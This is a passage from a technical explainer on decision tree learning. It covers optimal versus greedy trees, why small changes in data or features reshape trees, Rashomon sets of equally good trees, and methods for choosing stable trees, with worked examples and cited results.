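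More data did not remove the difference. With a depth limit, CART eventually stopped improving, because it kept choosing the same splits when given more cases. Without a limit, it kept improving on three large datasets, but its trees grew to as many as tens of thousands of nodes. Oates and Jensen had found that on smaller datasets, trees grew much larger with more data but improved little, so whether the extra leaves are worthwhile seems to depend partly on how much data there is to begin with.

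A smaller tree does not necessarily give shorter explanations. In experiments on artificial data, greedy trees were larger and deeper than optimal ones, but the average number of questions per case was nearly the same, because few cases reached the deepest paths. Optimal search thus helps someone who wants to check the whole model more than someone who wants the reason for a single typical prediction. (Even an optimal tree can ask questions that a particular prediction did not need.)

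Tuning matters a great deal for optimal trees, especially when data are scarce. A search allowed 32 leaves will fit noise if that lowers the training error. Van der Linden and colleagues found that on small samples, untuned optimal trees did worse than depth-limited CART, but tuned ones did better. In *MotherTree*, Wang and Johansson (2026) trained trees of depth 5 on 100 to 1,000 cases and did not tune the size of the optimal trees, which they found with DL8.5. With 200 cases, the average AUC on 30 two-class datasets was 0.604 for DL8.5 and 0.670 for CART. The lack of tuning may not explain the whole difference, because DL8.5 also had only five ranges to choose from for each numerical feature and optimised accuracy rather than AUC.

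*MotherTree* also introduces a different method for small samples, a neural network trained on a huge number of artificial datasets that outputs a complete tree in one step. With 100 cases, the network averaged an AUC of 0.668 on the same 30 datasets, against 0.647 for CART. With 1,000 cases, CART was ahead, 0.731 to 0.722. The network improves the choice of splits but doesn't make the tree smaller, because every tree it produces has the same depth.

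Computing time still limits optimal search. For trees of depth 4 and 100,000 cases, the program that van der Linden and colleagues used took minutes with 250 yes-or-no features and more than two hours with 300. Just 30 numerical features with ten thresholds each produce 300 yes-or-no features. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) notes that an interrupted search can leave an unfinished tree that is worse than a greedy one. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) shortens the search by merging the many cases that look identical once features have been reduced to a few thresholds. Merging made the search 8.2 times faster on average and up to 121 times faster, and the tree was still optimal for those thresholds. The same paper also considers only some of the features at a time, which is faster but may miss a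 feature that the best tree would have used.

### Small trees against larger models

Even the best tree of a given small size may predict much worse than a model that nobody can read. The table uses results from Fidone and colleagues for a rough comparison with boosted ensembles. It gives F1-scores, with the number of leaves in brackets.

| Dataset | TREVIS | DL8.5 | Boosted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
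| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.795 (13) | 0.805 (16) | 0.790 |
| Bank (marketing calls) | 0.851 (11) | 0.859 (15) | 0.841 |
| HELOC (credit) | 0.702 (8) | 0.707 (16) | 0.712 |
| Breast (tumours) | 0.964 (7) | 0.965 (6) | 0.966 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.792 (10) | 0.844 (29) | 0.848 |
| Spam (emails) | 0.873 (10) | 0.923 (32) | 0.922 |

On the first four datasets, a tree with 6 to 16 leaves does about as well as the ensemble. On the telescope and email data, a tree with ten leaves scores about 0.05 lower than the ensemble, and it needs around 30 leaves to match it. These figures probably overstate how well the trees compare, because a carefully tuned ensemble would probably have done better. The study used the ensemble to supply thresholds, and on the electricity data it scored 0.784, while a single DL8.5 tree scored 0.811.

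A FICO dataset on home-equity credit gives stronger evidence, because the company released it for a competition whose organisers assumed that no model could be both accurate and readable. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single tree reached about 72 percent accuracy on this dataset, comparable to the best neural networks and boosted trees. It adds that sparse trees of depth about 5 often perform like boosted ensembles on tabular data.

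Noise is a likely reason. Whether someone repays a loan depends on illness, luck and other things that no application form records. Suppose that chance reverses the outcome for a share q of cases. If one model captures the underlying pattern correctly more often than another by a margin g, the difference in their measured accuracy is only

g × (1 − 2q)

With a quarter of outcomes reversed, an advantage of 6 percentage points shrinks to 3. Noise also makes finer patterns harder to learn, which removes much of a complex model's advantage. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data, combined with the way analysts usually train models, leads to a larger share of models that perform about equally well. When many models are nearly as good as the best, a simple one is more likely to be among them. The paper lists criminal justice, healthcare,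 lending and education as areas where this share is often large. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) goes further, stating that very sparse models match complicated ones on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes.

That claim is too broad, because short trees ranked near the bottom for numerical outcomes in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. The gap also tends to persist when the outcome is precise and depends on many features at once, as with physical measurements.

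Boosted trees are no longer always the strongest rival. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many artificial datasets. Given a table of past cases, they predict the outcome of a new case without further training. The best-known family is TabPFN. Its makers report in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) that it outperforms tuned boosted trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, a widely used boosting program.

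The lead holds on only some datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared a newer version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored higher on the diabetes data (0.842 to 0.828) and the heart data (0.901 to 0.885), but XGBoost scored higher on two sets of hospital records, MIMIC (0.819 to 0.792) and eICU (0.792 to 0.759). On the other four, their scores were within 0.01 of each other.

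The gap between a single small tree and these models is harder to estimate. Wang and Johansson trained CART trees on a mixture of real outcomes and outcomes drawn from TabPFN's predictions, but they give no score for TabPFN itself. On the 30 two-class datasets, adding the drawn outcomes raised the average AUC from 0.731 to 0.738 with 1,000 cases and lowered it from 0.647 to 0.634 with 100. Learning from TabPFN therefore helped very little, although the method was crude, since each case contributed only one extra outcome drawn at random. Where noise limits accuracy, as it may in credit and reoffending data, a foundation model has little room to improve on a good small tree. On precise data with many relevant features, it probably outperforms a small tree by even more than boosted trees do.

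Better learning methods can remove the unnecessary leaves that greedy learning adds, but they cannot shrink a tree below the size the function requires. For some functions, such as a majority vote over many symptoms, even the smallest exact tree is enormous.

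## Why can a small change in the data or features produce a different tree?

When two splits score almost the same, a few cases can determine which one a greedy algorithm selects. The algorithm then bases every later split on the groups that the selected split produces.

### Two tests that nearly tie

Suppose a clinic has records of 100 patients, 50 of whom have a disease. Two blood tests, A and B, each come out high or low.

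| | High on both | High on A only | High on B only | Low on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 31 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Healthy | 2 | 8 | 9 | 31 |

Test A splits the patients in half, with 40 ill patients on the high side and 10 on the low side. Its weighted Gini impurity is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.320. Test B also splits them in half, with 39 ill patients on one side and 11 on the other, and has an impurity of 0.343. CART puts A at the root because its impurity is lower.

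Replacing one ill patient who was high on A only with one who is high on B only makes the two tests tie at 0.332. After a second such replacement, B scores 0.320 and A scores 0.343, so B becomes the root.

Only two records have changed, but 34 of the 100 patients are high on one test and low on the other, so they move to the opposite side of the tree when B replaces A as the first split. The algorithm then looks for the next split on each side in a group where about a third of the patients are different. Age might be the best second split among patients with a high A but useless among patients with a high B. The algorithm would then split on something else, which changes the groups below that split too, and the differences can continue down to the leaves.

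Li (2001), in *Instability of Decision Tree Classification Algorithms*, measures how close two splits are by the smallest change in the data that could reverse their order. In the clinic example, two replacements are enough. Random sampling can also reverse the order. If the table gives the true proportions in a large population, test A is right and B is wrong for 18 patients in 100, while B is right and A is wrong for 16. In a random sample of 100, A's expected lead is two patients, with a standard deviation of nearly six, so B would be chosen for the root in about 37 percent of samples. With 1,000 patients, B would be chosen about 14 percent of the time, and with 10,000, about once in 3,000 samples.

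More data makes the choice between two nearly equal splits at the root more stable, but it helps less further down, where each node holds only part of the data. A tree with more splits is also more likely to change. A full tree of depth 3 has seven splits. If each has a 90 percent chance of recurring in a new sample, given that the splits above it recurred, the whole tree recurs about 48 percent of the time.

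Different thresholds on a single feature can also score almost equally well. Dannegger (1997), in *Tree stability diagnostics and some remedies against instability*, grew a tree to predict relapse in breast cancer patients. The root split was on the number of affected lymph nodes, and the threshold between six and seven nodes was clearly the best. A later split used the level of PAI, a substance measured in the tumour. The scores for the possible PAI thresholds had two separate peaks, and when Dannegger repeatedly resampled the patients at that node, the confidence interval for the threshold covered both. Dannegger attributes much of the variability of trees to splitting continuous features that have no natural dividing point.

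### When a different tree gives the same predictions

A tree's splits can change (structural instability) without an equally large change in its predictions (predictive instability). *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* distinguishes measures of the two and calls agreement between predictions "semantic stability".

In the clinic example, the effect of swapping A and B depends on the tree's depth. If the trees stop after one split, the one that uses A and the one that uses B each classify 80 of their 100 training patients correctly, but they disagree on 34. If they continue to depth 2 and no other feature is useful, the first tree splits on B below A and the second splits on A below B. Both then have the same four groups as leaves, so if they are trained on the same records, they give every patient the same prediction. A reader who assumes the root is the most important feature would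 still draw opposite conclusions from the two trees.

Philipp, Zeileis and Strobl (2016), in *A Toolkit for Stability Assessment of Tree-Based Learners*, found something similar in data on the 1,317 passengers of the Titanic. Their algorithm, which chooses splits by significance tests, first split on the fare, at 15.02. They then drew a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the original data but drawn from it with replacement, and the new tree split first on gender. The two trees looked quite different, but both separated men from women and second class from third, and both had a split at age 4. Over 500 bootstrap samples, every tree used gender and class, 92 percent used the fare, and 79 percent used the number of siblings or spouses aboard. Philipp and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether individual splits recur, since whole trees can look different but have nearly the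 same interpretation. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37 percent of the cases on average, so this changed the data much more than replacing two patients in 100.

Introduction to Machine Learning, a set of lecture slides from Munich, shows the effect of a much smaller change. The example uses a tree that predicts whether each of 699 breast tumours is benign or malignant from nine features. Deleting one observation produced a tree that looked very different and changed 17 predictions on the training data, 6 from benign to malignant and 11 from malignant to benign. That is about 2.4 percent of the cases, which is modest compared with the change in structure but serious for the patients concerned. The example proves that deleting one case can substantially change a tree, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the lecturer may have chosen a deletion with an especially large effect.

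Breiman (2001) reports that removing a random 2 to 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error on test data. He explains that many different models have about the same error, so a slight change in the data can move the algorithm from one to another. Trees with the same error rate can still treat many people differently. If two trees each misclassify 20 percent of people, they can disagree on as many as 40 percent.

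People who use trees to learn about causes may care about a tree's structure even when its predictions are good. Turney's *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* describes work with engineers who used trees to find out why a factory sometimes had low yields. The engineers had good reason to think the causes were fairly constant, and they lost confidence when new batches of data gave radically different trees. Showing them that the trees predicted accurately did not restore their confidence.

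Turney nevertheless defines stability by predictions:

stability = expected value of P(f₁(a) = f₂(a))

Here f₁ and f₂ are trees trained on separate samples from the same source, and a is a randomly chosen case. Unlike a comparison of splits, this measure correctly treats two trees with the same rules in a different order as identical. The result depends on which cases a is chosen from, and this choice matters most when features are correlated.

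### Adding, dropping and rounding features

Greedy learning considers a new feature alongside the existing ones at every node. If the new feature never gives the best split, the tree stays the same. If it is chosen only near the bottom, as irrelevant features sometimes are by luck, one branch changes, but if it is chosen at the root, the whole tree may change. Removing a feature has no effect if the tree never used it. Otherwise, the algorithm has to replace each split that used it and regrow everything below.

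When two features are correlated, one can hide the other. Suppose the clinic adds a test C that gives the same result as A for 98 of the original 100 patients, but misses one ill patient whom A catches and raises one false alarm that A does not. Splitting on C at the root then gives the same impurity as splitting on B, 0.343. After the tree has split on A, a further split on B lowers the impurity on each side by about 0.075, whereas a split on C lowers it by less than 0.002. C will probably never appear in the tree, in which case its importance score will be zero. But if the clinic stops offering A, C ties with B for the root split. A feature's absence from a tree is therefore poor evidence that it is unrelated to the outcome.

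Because tests A and C are so similar, a tree can easily split on A with one sample and on C with the next. Turney notes that measuring agreement on ordinary data would hide this swap. A tree that splits only on A and a tree that splits only on C give the same answer for 98 percent of these patients, but for only half of cases where A and C vary independently. Turney therefore prefers to test agreement on artificial cases in which every combination of feature values is equally likely. This exposes the swap, but many of the combinations may never occur. The 98 percent figure is the better guide to agreement on the clinic's next patients, though agreement could fall toward half if a new drug affected one test and not the other.

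Rounding or binning a feature removes some of its possible thresholds. If the clinic records age by decade, the tree can no longer split at 47. If 47 was the best threshold, age now scores slightly worse, and in a near-tie it loses the node to another feature. Features with more thresholds also have an advantage. A feature with 100 distinct values can split the cases in 99 ways and a yes-or-no feature in only one, so the first has many more chances to score well by luck. Dannegger corrected for this at one node of the breast cancer tree by repeatedly shuffling the outcomes among the patients and searching for the best split each time. A feature's corrected p-value was roughly the share of shuffles in which it scored at least as well as it had on the real data. After the correction, PAI, which has many distinct values, fell from first place to third, and progesterone receptor status, a yes-or-no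 feature, came first.

Changing the scale of a feature, for example by taking the logarithm of income, doesn't change how CART groups the training cases, but it can move the threshold. Suppose the training incomes on either side of a split are €20,000 and €40,000. A program that puts the threshold halfway between them uses €30,000. On the logarithmic scale, the halfway point is about €28,300, so a new applicant who earns €29,000 goes left in the first tree and right in the second.

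*Splitting matters* (Galili and Meilijson, 2016) calculates the error caused by threshold placement for an evenly spread feature with one sharp cut-off. With ten training cases, a threshold halfway between the two values on either side of the split puts about 4 percent of new cases on the wrong side, and a threshold at the lower value puts about 9 percent there. With 100 cases, both errors are about a tenth as large. Software packages place thresholds differently, so two programs can split the training data identically and still disagree about a new case. The effect is small near the root of a tree grown on thousands of cases, but it may matter in nodes with only ten or twenty.

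### Are linear models any steadier?

A linear model has no root whose replacement changes everything below it, but its weights can be very unstable when features are correlated. Take two features, both scaled to have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99, such as two measures of the size of a house. Suppose that each truly has a weight of 0.5, the noise has variance 1, and there are 100 cases. The standard error of each weight is

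√[1 / (100 × (1 − 0.99²))] ≈ 0.71

The sum of the two weights has a standard error of only 0.10, so the data determine the combined effect well. But they contain little information about how to divide it between the two features, and each feature gets a negative weight in about a quarter of samples. Predictions for ordinary houses barely change from sample to sample, but a reader who interprets the weights one at a time will sometimes conclude that a larger house is worth less.

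This also happens with real data. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, reproduce an earlier result from a linear regression that estimated the effort software projects would take. The earlier researchers fitted it to 20 samples, each containing 66 percent of the same dataset. About half a dozen weights changed sign, so the same feature appeared to increase effort in some samples and reduce it in others.

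Ridge regression stabilizes the weights by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of their squares, to the squared error. In the house example, a λ of 10 lowers each weight's standard error from 0.71 to about 0.08 and shrinks the average weight from 0.50 to 0.48. A wrong sign becomes extremely unlikely. But ridge regression also tends to give correlated features similar weights, even when their true weights differ. If the true weights were 1 and 0, the same penalty would give average weights of about 0.52 and 0.43. A person who fitted the model to several samples would get nearly the same misleading weights each time.

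Linear models become much less stable when an analyst keeps only a few features. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the models it produces. His unstable procedures include CART, neural networks and subset selection, which fits a linear regression using only the most useful features. He classes ridge regression as stable.

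The difference between subset selection and ridge regression is easiest to see when features are uncorrelated and on the same scale. If ordinary regression gives a feature the weight b, subset selection keeps b when its size is at least some cut-off λ and otherwise sets it to zero. Ridge regression uses b/(1 + λ). Suppose λ is 1 and a small change in the data lowers b from 1.01 to 0.99. Subset selection changes the weight from 1.01 to 0, while ridge regression changes it from 0.505 to 0.495. Like subset selection, a tree makes an all-or-nothing choice when it selects a feature at a node.

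Breiman measured how much instability increases prediction error in simulations with 60 cases and 30 features. In each of 500 repetitions, cross-validation picked one model from a series of models of different sizes, and Breiman compared its true error with that of the best model in the series. On a scale where noise alone contributes 60, the average loss from picking the wrong model was 10.5 for subset selection and 3.6 for ridge regression. In one simulated dataset, Breiman also left out each case in turn and selected six features each time. The 60 resulting models fitted the data about equally well, but their true errors varied about ten times as much as their fit did. Ridge regression was more stable but did not always predict better, because it did poorly when only a few features had large effects.

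A fair comparison therefore depends on how many features the linear model uses. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) describes linear regression on all the features as fairly stable, and notes that stability falls as the number of features falls. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features from 30, and many of them may fit almost equally well. Breiman (2001) similarly warns that when a logistic regression is cut from 15 features to four, a slight change in the data can lead to a different four. A bank that replaces an unstable tree with a four-feature scorecard may find that the choice of features is unstable instead. A ridge model with all 30 features would be more stable but take longer to read.

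### Noise in the leaves and noise in the splits

A person's predicted risk can change from one sample to the next because different splits put the person in a different group, or because the same group now has a different average. In the clinic, 9 of the 17 patients who were high only on A were ill, and after the two replacements 7 of 15 were. The group's estimated risk falls from 53 to 47 percent, which is enough to change the predicted class even if the conditions defining the leaf stay the same.

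Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, separates these two sources. For a leaf with n training cases and a true probability p,

leaf regret = p(1 − p)/n

Leaf regret is the variance of a leaf's estimated probability when the splits stay fixed. For a leaf with 9 ill patients out of 17, it is about 0.015, or a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Structural regret is the variance in a person's prediction caused by changes in the splits. The total variance is the average leaf regret plus the structural regret.

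Cavus tested this decomposition on three datasets about lending and bank marketing. Cavus used logistic regression to estimate a probability for each person, drew 200 alternative sets of outcomes from these probabilities, and grew a tree on each set. The people and their features stayed the same, so the trees differed only because the randomly drawn outcomes did. The two parts of the decomposition added up almost exactly to the variance in the simulations. Their average sizes were as follows.

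| Dataset | Leaf regret | Structural regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards in Taiwan | 0.000096 | 0.001473 | 15.3 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.001511 | 0.010521 | 7.0 |
| Bank marketing | 0.000120 | 0.001520 | 12.7 |

The ratios look less extreme as standard deviations. For home-equity loans, changes in the splits typically moved a predicted probability by about 10 percentage points, and noise within leaves moved it by about 4. The ratios probably also overstate the difference. Cavus estimates structural regret as the variance of the whole prediction across trees grown on resampled data, which includes some leaf noise. Subtracting the leaf regret would lower each ratio by one. The formula for leaf regret, with the observed share in place of p, also gives zero for any leaf whose cases all had the same outcome, even if there were only three. Structure still appears to be the larger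 source of instability, so raising the minimum leaf size may leave much of it.

Cavus suggests that a lender could use these measures to decide which applications to pass to a person. On a German credit dataset, removing the least stable cases raised recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds) from 92 to 100 percent, but on several other datasets recall fell towards zero. Cavus takes this fall as a sign that the positive predictions there were arbitrary. Alternatively, the most stable predictions may have been nearly all for the more common outcome, so that the remaining positives were the ones the tree consistently missed.

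Rayegan and colleagues studied instability on a larger scale, using 127 datasets, most of them about software engineering tasks such as choosing settings for a database. Their program looks up the results of only a few configurations and grows a regression tree from them to predict the quality of the others. They ran the program 20 times on each dataset, changing only the random seed, and compared the predictions for 100 configurations that the trees had not seen. They counted the runs as agreeing on a configuration if the standard deviation of the 20 predictions was less than 0.35 times the standard deviation of the true scores across the dataset.

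With the default settings, the runs agreed on 364 of 12,700 configurations, or 2.9 percent. The researchers then raised the number of labelled rows from 20 to 50, required at least three cases in each leaf instead of two, replaced entropy with Gini impurity as the splitting criterion, and changed the rule for choosing which rows to label. Agreement rose to 13.7 percent, and the recommended configurations also improved. When the researchers loosened the threshold from 0.35 to 1, the loosest they tried, agreement was 31.7 percent with the old settings and 65.8 percent with the new ones.

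We can't infer much from these figures about small changes to a large dataset, because each run used a different set of 20 or 50 rows. With samples of 20 patients, test B in the clinic would beat test A about 44 percent of the time. Rayegan and colleagues' more general finding is that the overlap in features between pairs of trees hardly changed under the new settings, even though the trees' predictions agreed much more often. Their measure of overlap gave more weight to features near the root.

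Rayegan and colleagues conclude that structural instability does not need fixing, because users can rely on recommendations that agree. That is reasonable for an engineer who only wants a good configuration, but one who reads the tree to learn which settings matter would still get an answer that depends on the random seed. The researchers themselves warn against treating the features in any single tree as the explanation of a recommendation.

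## What can one tree tell us when many different trees fit equally well?

A learning algorithm returns one tree, although thousands of others may fit the data almost as well. That tree still gives the exact reason for its predictions, but it is much weaker evidence about which features matter in the world.

Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose performance is within a small margin of the best. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it for trees using the score that a search for an optimal sparse tree minimises, the training error plus a penalty λ for each leaf. If Obj(t) is the score of tree t, and t* is the tree with the lowest score up to some depth, the Rashomon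 set is

R(ε) = { t : Obj(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(t*) }

In the clinic with two blood tests, a tree that splits once on test A misclassifies 20 of the 100 patients, and one that splits once on test B misclassifies 22. With λ at 0.01, they score 0.22 and 0.24. No tree that uses these two tests scores below 0.22, so a 10 percent margin admits every tree that scores up to 0.242.

Eight trees qualify if each leaf predicts its more common class. Four have A at the root and four have B. The eight trees give only four different rules for calling a patient ill: high on A, high on B, high on both, and high on at least one. All four rules give the same prediction for the 66 patients whose two test results match. For the other 34, two rules predict illness and two predict health.

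### Listing every good tree

TreeFARMS, a program by Xin and colleagues, was the first to list the whole set for sparse trees. It adapts GOSDT's branch-and-bound search but drops a partly built tree only if no way of finishing it would bring the score within the margin. Its estimate of the best possible score includes the mistakes in finished leaves, the penalty for the leaves so far, and the mistakes no tree can avoid because some cases have identical features but different outcomes.

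TreeFARMS saves memory by storing each shared subtree once. If any of 10 left subtrees can go with any of 20 right subtrees below the same first split, 30 stored subtrees represent 200 trees.

The analyst has to choose the margin before TreeFARMS starts, and a run that stops early may have missed the best trees. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, solved this by listing the trees from best to worst. At each split, their program combines subtrees in order of their scores. If the two best left subtrees add 0.10 and 0.40 to the score, and the two best right subtrees add 0.10 and 0.32, then the best combination scores 0.20, the next 0.42 and the third 0.50. The program computes each combination only when it is needed, so an analyst can stop after the best 100 trees. SORTeD was also up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS at listing the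 whole set.

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAXIS, which, unlike exact methods, is not guaranteed to find every good tree. For each possible split, it uses a quick method to build a good tree on each side, adds the two scores, and drops the split if the total is over the limit. It can miss a good tree if the quick method does badly on one side. On 22 datasets with an exact list available, it found at least 98 percent of the good trees on average. On Churn, a dataset with 472 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTeD about 34 hours, while TreeFARMS did not finish within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. PRAXIS also handled a physics dataset with 11 million cases in 40 minutes, but no exact method finished on that dataset, so the share of good trees it found there is unknown.

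Retraining a tree on many random samples finds far fewer good trees than these programs do. On Monk2, a small artificial dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. In about the same time, the most productive resampling methods produced around 20,000 different trees, and most trees from resampling methods were not good enough to belong to the set.

### How different are the good trees?

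McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, counted the good trees on four datasets. They limited the depth to 3, set λ to 0.01, and counted a tree as good if it scored at most 0.02 above the best. The middle column of the table leaves out trees in which a final split leads to the same prediction on both sides. The last column groups trees that always give the same predictions as each other and counts each group as a single rule. All figures are averages over five training samples.

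| Dataset | Good trees | Without pointless final splits | Different prediction rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (accepting an offer) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine (quality) | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast tumours) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

About 80 to 92 percent of the trees therefore duplicate the predictions of another tree in the set. These duplicates can still differ greatly in how important they make each feature look. One of the clinic's eight trees splits on B at the root and on A on both sides. It predicts illness exactly when A is high, so B never changes the prediction. Yet B receives 61 percent of the tree's total importance, because the first split reduces the Gini impurity more than the later ones. McTavish and colleagues found a similar problem in data where the outcome depended equally on ten features. Greedy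 learning produced three trees with identical predictions but very different importance scores, and some of the ten features scored close to zero, as did the two irrelevant features.

Duplicate trees also distort any count of how many good trees rely on a feature, because a rule that can be written as 50 different trees counts 50 times. In a simulation with known feature importances, counting each rule once brought the estimates closer to the true values for all three features.

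The number of distinct rules doesn't show how many people the rules treat differently. Two rules may disagree only about a combination of features that almost nobody has. The number also depends heavily on the settings. For COMPAS, Xin and colleagues report about a trillion trees with λ at 0.005 and a margin of 15 percent.

A wide margin can include trees that the data show to be worse. If two trees disagree on 10 percent of the 6,907 people in COMPAS, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. A tree with as many leaves as the best one but two points more error is therefore probably worse on new cases too. With the same rate of disagreement on the 569 tumours in the Wisconsin data, the standard error would be 1.3 points, so a two-point gap could easily be chance. Analysts may accept two points more error for a tree they prefer, but they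 should not call the two trees equally good without checking whether the gap could be chance.

### Which features do all the good trees need?

Xin and colleagues measure how much a tree relies on a feature by swapping that feature's values between cases and dividing the new score by the old one. A ratio of 1 means the tree scores just as well with the wrong values. The minimum and maximum ratios across the Rashomon set show how much the good trees can differ in their reliance on the feature. In data on who accepts a coupon for a bar, two features that recorded how often people went to bars had by far the highest minimum and maximum ratios, so every good tree relied on them. On COMPAS, the number of earlier offences was very important to some good trees, but a high maximum is no evidence that the other trees need it.

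A low minimum can be misleading when features are correlated. The clinic's test C gave nearly the same results as test A. Some good trees use C instead of A, and others use A instead of C, so both have a minimum of 1. This does not mean that the clinic could drop both tests.

Other kinds of model can rely on different features than trees do. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* compares several models of FICO's credit data with accuracies between 72 and 74 percent. One feature is a measure of how much of their available credit people were using. Scrambling it raised the error of a logistic regression by 23 percent but had no effect on an additive risk model. So a feature that every good tree relies on may be unnecessary in a good model of another kind.

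Arslan and colleagues tested whether a few trees are enough to identify the important features. They removed each feature in turn and measured how much worse the best remaining trees scored. They then compared rankings based on the best tree alone, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000. The top five features from the single best tree closely matched those from 10,000 trees on 19 of 29 datasets, and the top five from 100 trees did so on 26. The complete rankings agreed much less often, on five datasets with one tree and 17 with 100. An analyst who wants only a short list of important features may therefore need just 100 trees, but the order of features below the top five is less reliable.

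### Is it good or bad to have many good trees?

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, argue that if a small change in the data greatly changes a model, that model cannot provide trustworthy knowledge of the underlying problem. They imagine a hospital that trains a tree on a small dataset and retrains it as more patients arrive. If the new tree looks nothing like the old one, doctors who had learned to use the first have good reason to hesitate to trust the second.

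Cynthia Rudin and colleagues see the variety mostly as an advantage. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, they report that users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model an algorithm gives them, because they can see its flaws. Normally users would have to turn each objection into a mathematical constraint and retrain. With a full list of good trees, they can search for one that is fairer, or one in which the predicted risk never falls as the number of earlier offences rises. The interactive program TimberTrek lets people browse such a list, and the paper shows it displaying the 1,365 best trees for COMPAS.

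Of the clinic's four rules, the best-scoring tree uses only test A. Its 20 mistakes include missing ten of the 50 ill patients. The rule "high on at least one test" makes 21 mistakes, but only two are missed patients and the other 19 are false alarms. A doctor who considers a missed case much worse than a false alarm should prefer the second rule. Xin and colleagues give a more extreme example from real data, where the best-scoring tree had no splits, so it predicted the same outcome for everyone. The list also contained a six-leaf tree that did best when errors in each class counted equally.

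A lender could also misuse the freedom to choose by searching thousands of trees for the one that looks most acceptable to a regulator, then presenting it as what it found in the data. Anyone reading the tree needs to know how the lender chose it.

The two groups disagree less than it seems, because an explanation can support two different claims. One is about how the model decides. If the clinic uses the tree that splits on A, "the prediction was illness because test A was high" is true, however many other trees would have fitted. Instability affects only how long the explanation stays true. A loan applicant might spend a year saving to meet a condition in the lender's tree, and then find that the lender has retrained the tree and the condition is gone.

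The other kind of claim is about how the world works, such as "test A matters for this disease and test B does not". A tree that uses only B and makes just two more mistakes is strong evidence against that claim. The same problem arises with other kinds of model. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's work, points out that models can reach indistinguishable accuracy while processing the data in substantially different ways. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* agrees, and warns that a feature one model uses heavily may not matter in every good model. Bertsimas and Digalakis are therefore right when the goal is to understand the problem, and Rudin and colleagues are right that someone who needs a usable model benefits from having several to choose from.

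Even for a single decision, an accurate account of how the model reached its prediction may not show that the evidence favoured that prediction. The clinic's tree gives an exact reason for its prediction about a patient who is high on A but low on B, although two of the four good rules would have predicted the opposite.

The full list can be more stable than the best tree on it. Xin and colleagues prove that if an analyst removes k of n cases, the new best tree is still in the original Rashomon set whenever

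ε ≥ 2k / (n × Obj(t*))

For example, if the best score is 0.25, a margin of 8 percent is enough to include whichever tree becomes best after any 1 percent of the cases are removed. Similarly, in the clinic example, replacing two patients moved B to the root, but the tree with B at the root was already on the list. The guarantee does not cover greedy trees, which may score too poorly to be in the set.

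### Averaging many trees

The oldest remedy for instability is to combine many trees. Bagging grows each tree on a different bootstrap sample and averages their predictions or takes a vote. A random forest does the same but lets each split consider only a random selection of the features. Suppose that one tree's prediction has variance v, and that the predictions of any two trees have correlation r. The average of B trees then has variance

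rv + (1 − r)v/B

If each tree's prediction has variance v and the correlation r between any two trees is 0.3, averaging 500 trees reduces the variance to about 30 percent of v. Adding more trees can't bring it below rv. Random forests can go lower than bagging because limiting the features available at each split makes the trees less correlated.

When 500 trees are averaged, 500 paths contribute to each prediction, and no person can read them as one reason. Bertsimas and Digalakis quote Breiman's own warning that "stabilization by averaging is not a panacea" and his question of whether a more stable single tree was possible. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) notes that many different ensembles may also fit equally well, so averaging may not settle which model to interpret.

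### Choosing a stable tree

Bertsimas and Digalakis take up Breiman's question by looking for a single tree that resembles many others. This requires a distance between trees. They describe each path by the range it allows for each feature and by its predicted class. For a numerical feature, the distance between two paths is

(difference between upper limits + difference between lower limits) / (2 × range of the feature)

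They add these distances over all features, count categories in a similar way, and add a penalty if the predicted classes differ. A solver then matches the paths of the two trees to minimize the total distance. If one tree has more paths, each unmatched path adds an amount that depends on how much of its features' ranges it covers. The order of the splits along a path does not affect the distance.

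Suppose age runs from 0 to 100, and two one-split trees divide it at 40 and at 50. Each pair of matching paths is 0.05 apart, so the trees are 0.10 apart. With the penalty the researchers suggest, this is 1.25 percent of their upper bound for trees of that depth. The distance between the clinic's one-split trees on A and B is 25 percent of the bound, because they use different features.

To find a stable tree, the researchers grow one collection of trees on part of the training data and another on all of it, using bootstrap samples and many settings for depth and leaf size. For each tree in the second collection, they calculate its average distance from the trees in the first and its AUC on held-out cases. They keep a tree only if every tree that beats it on one measure does worse on the other. This left five trees on average, and the user picks one.

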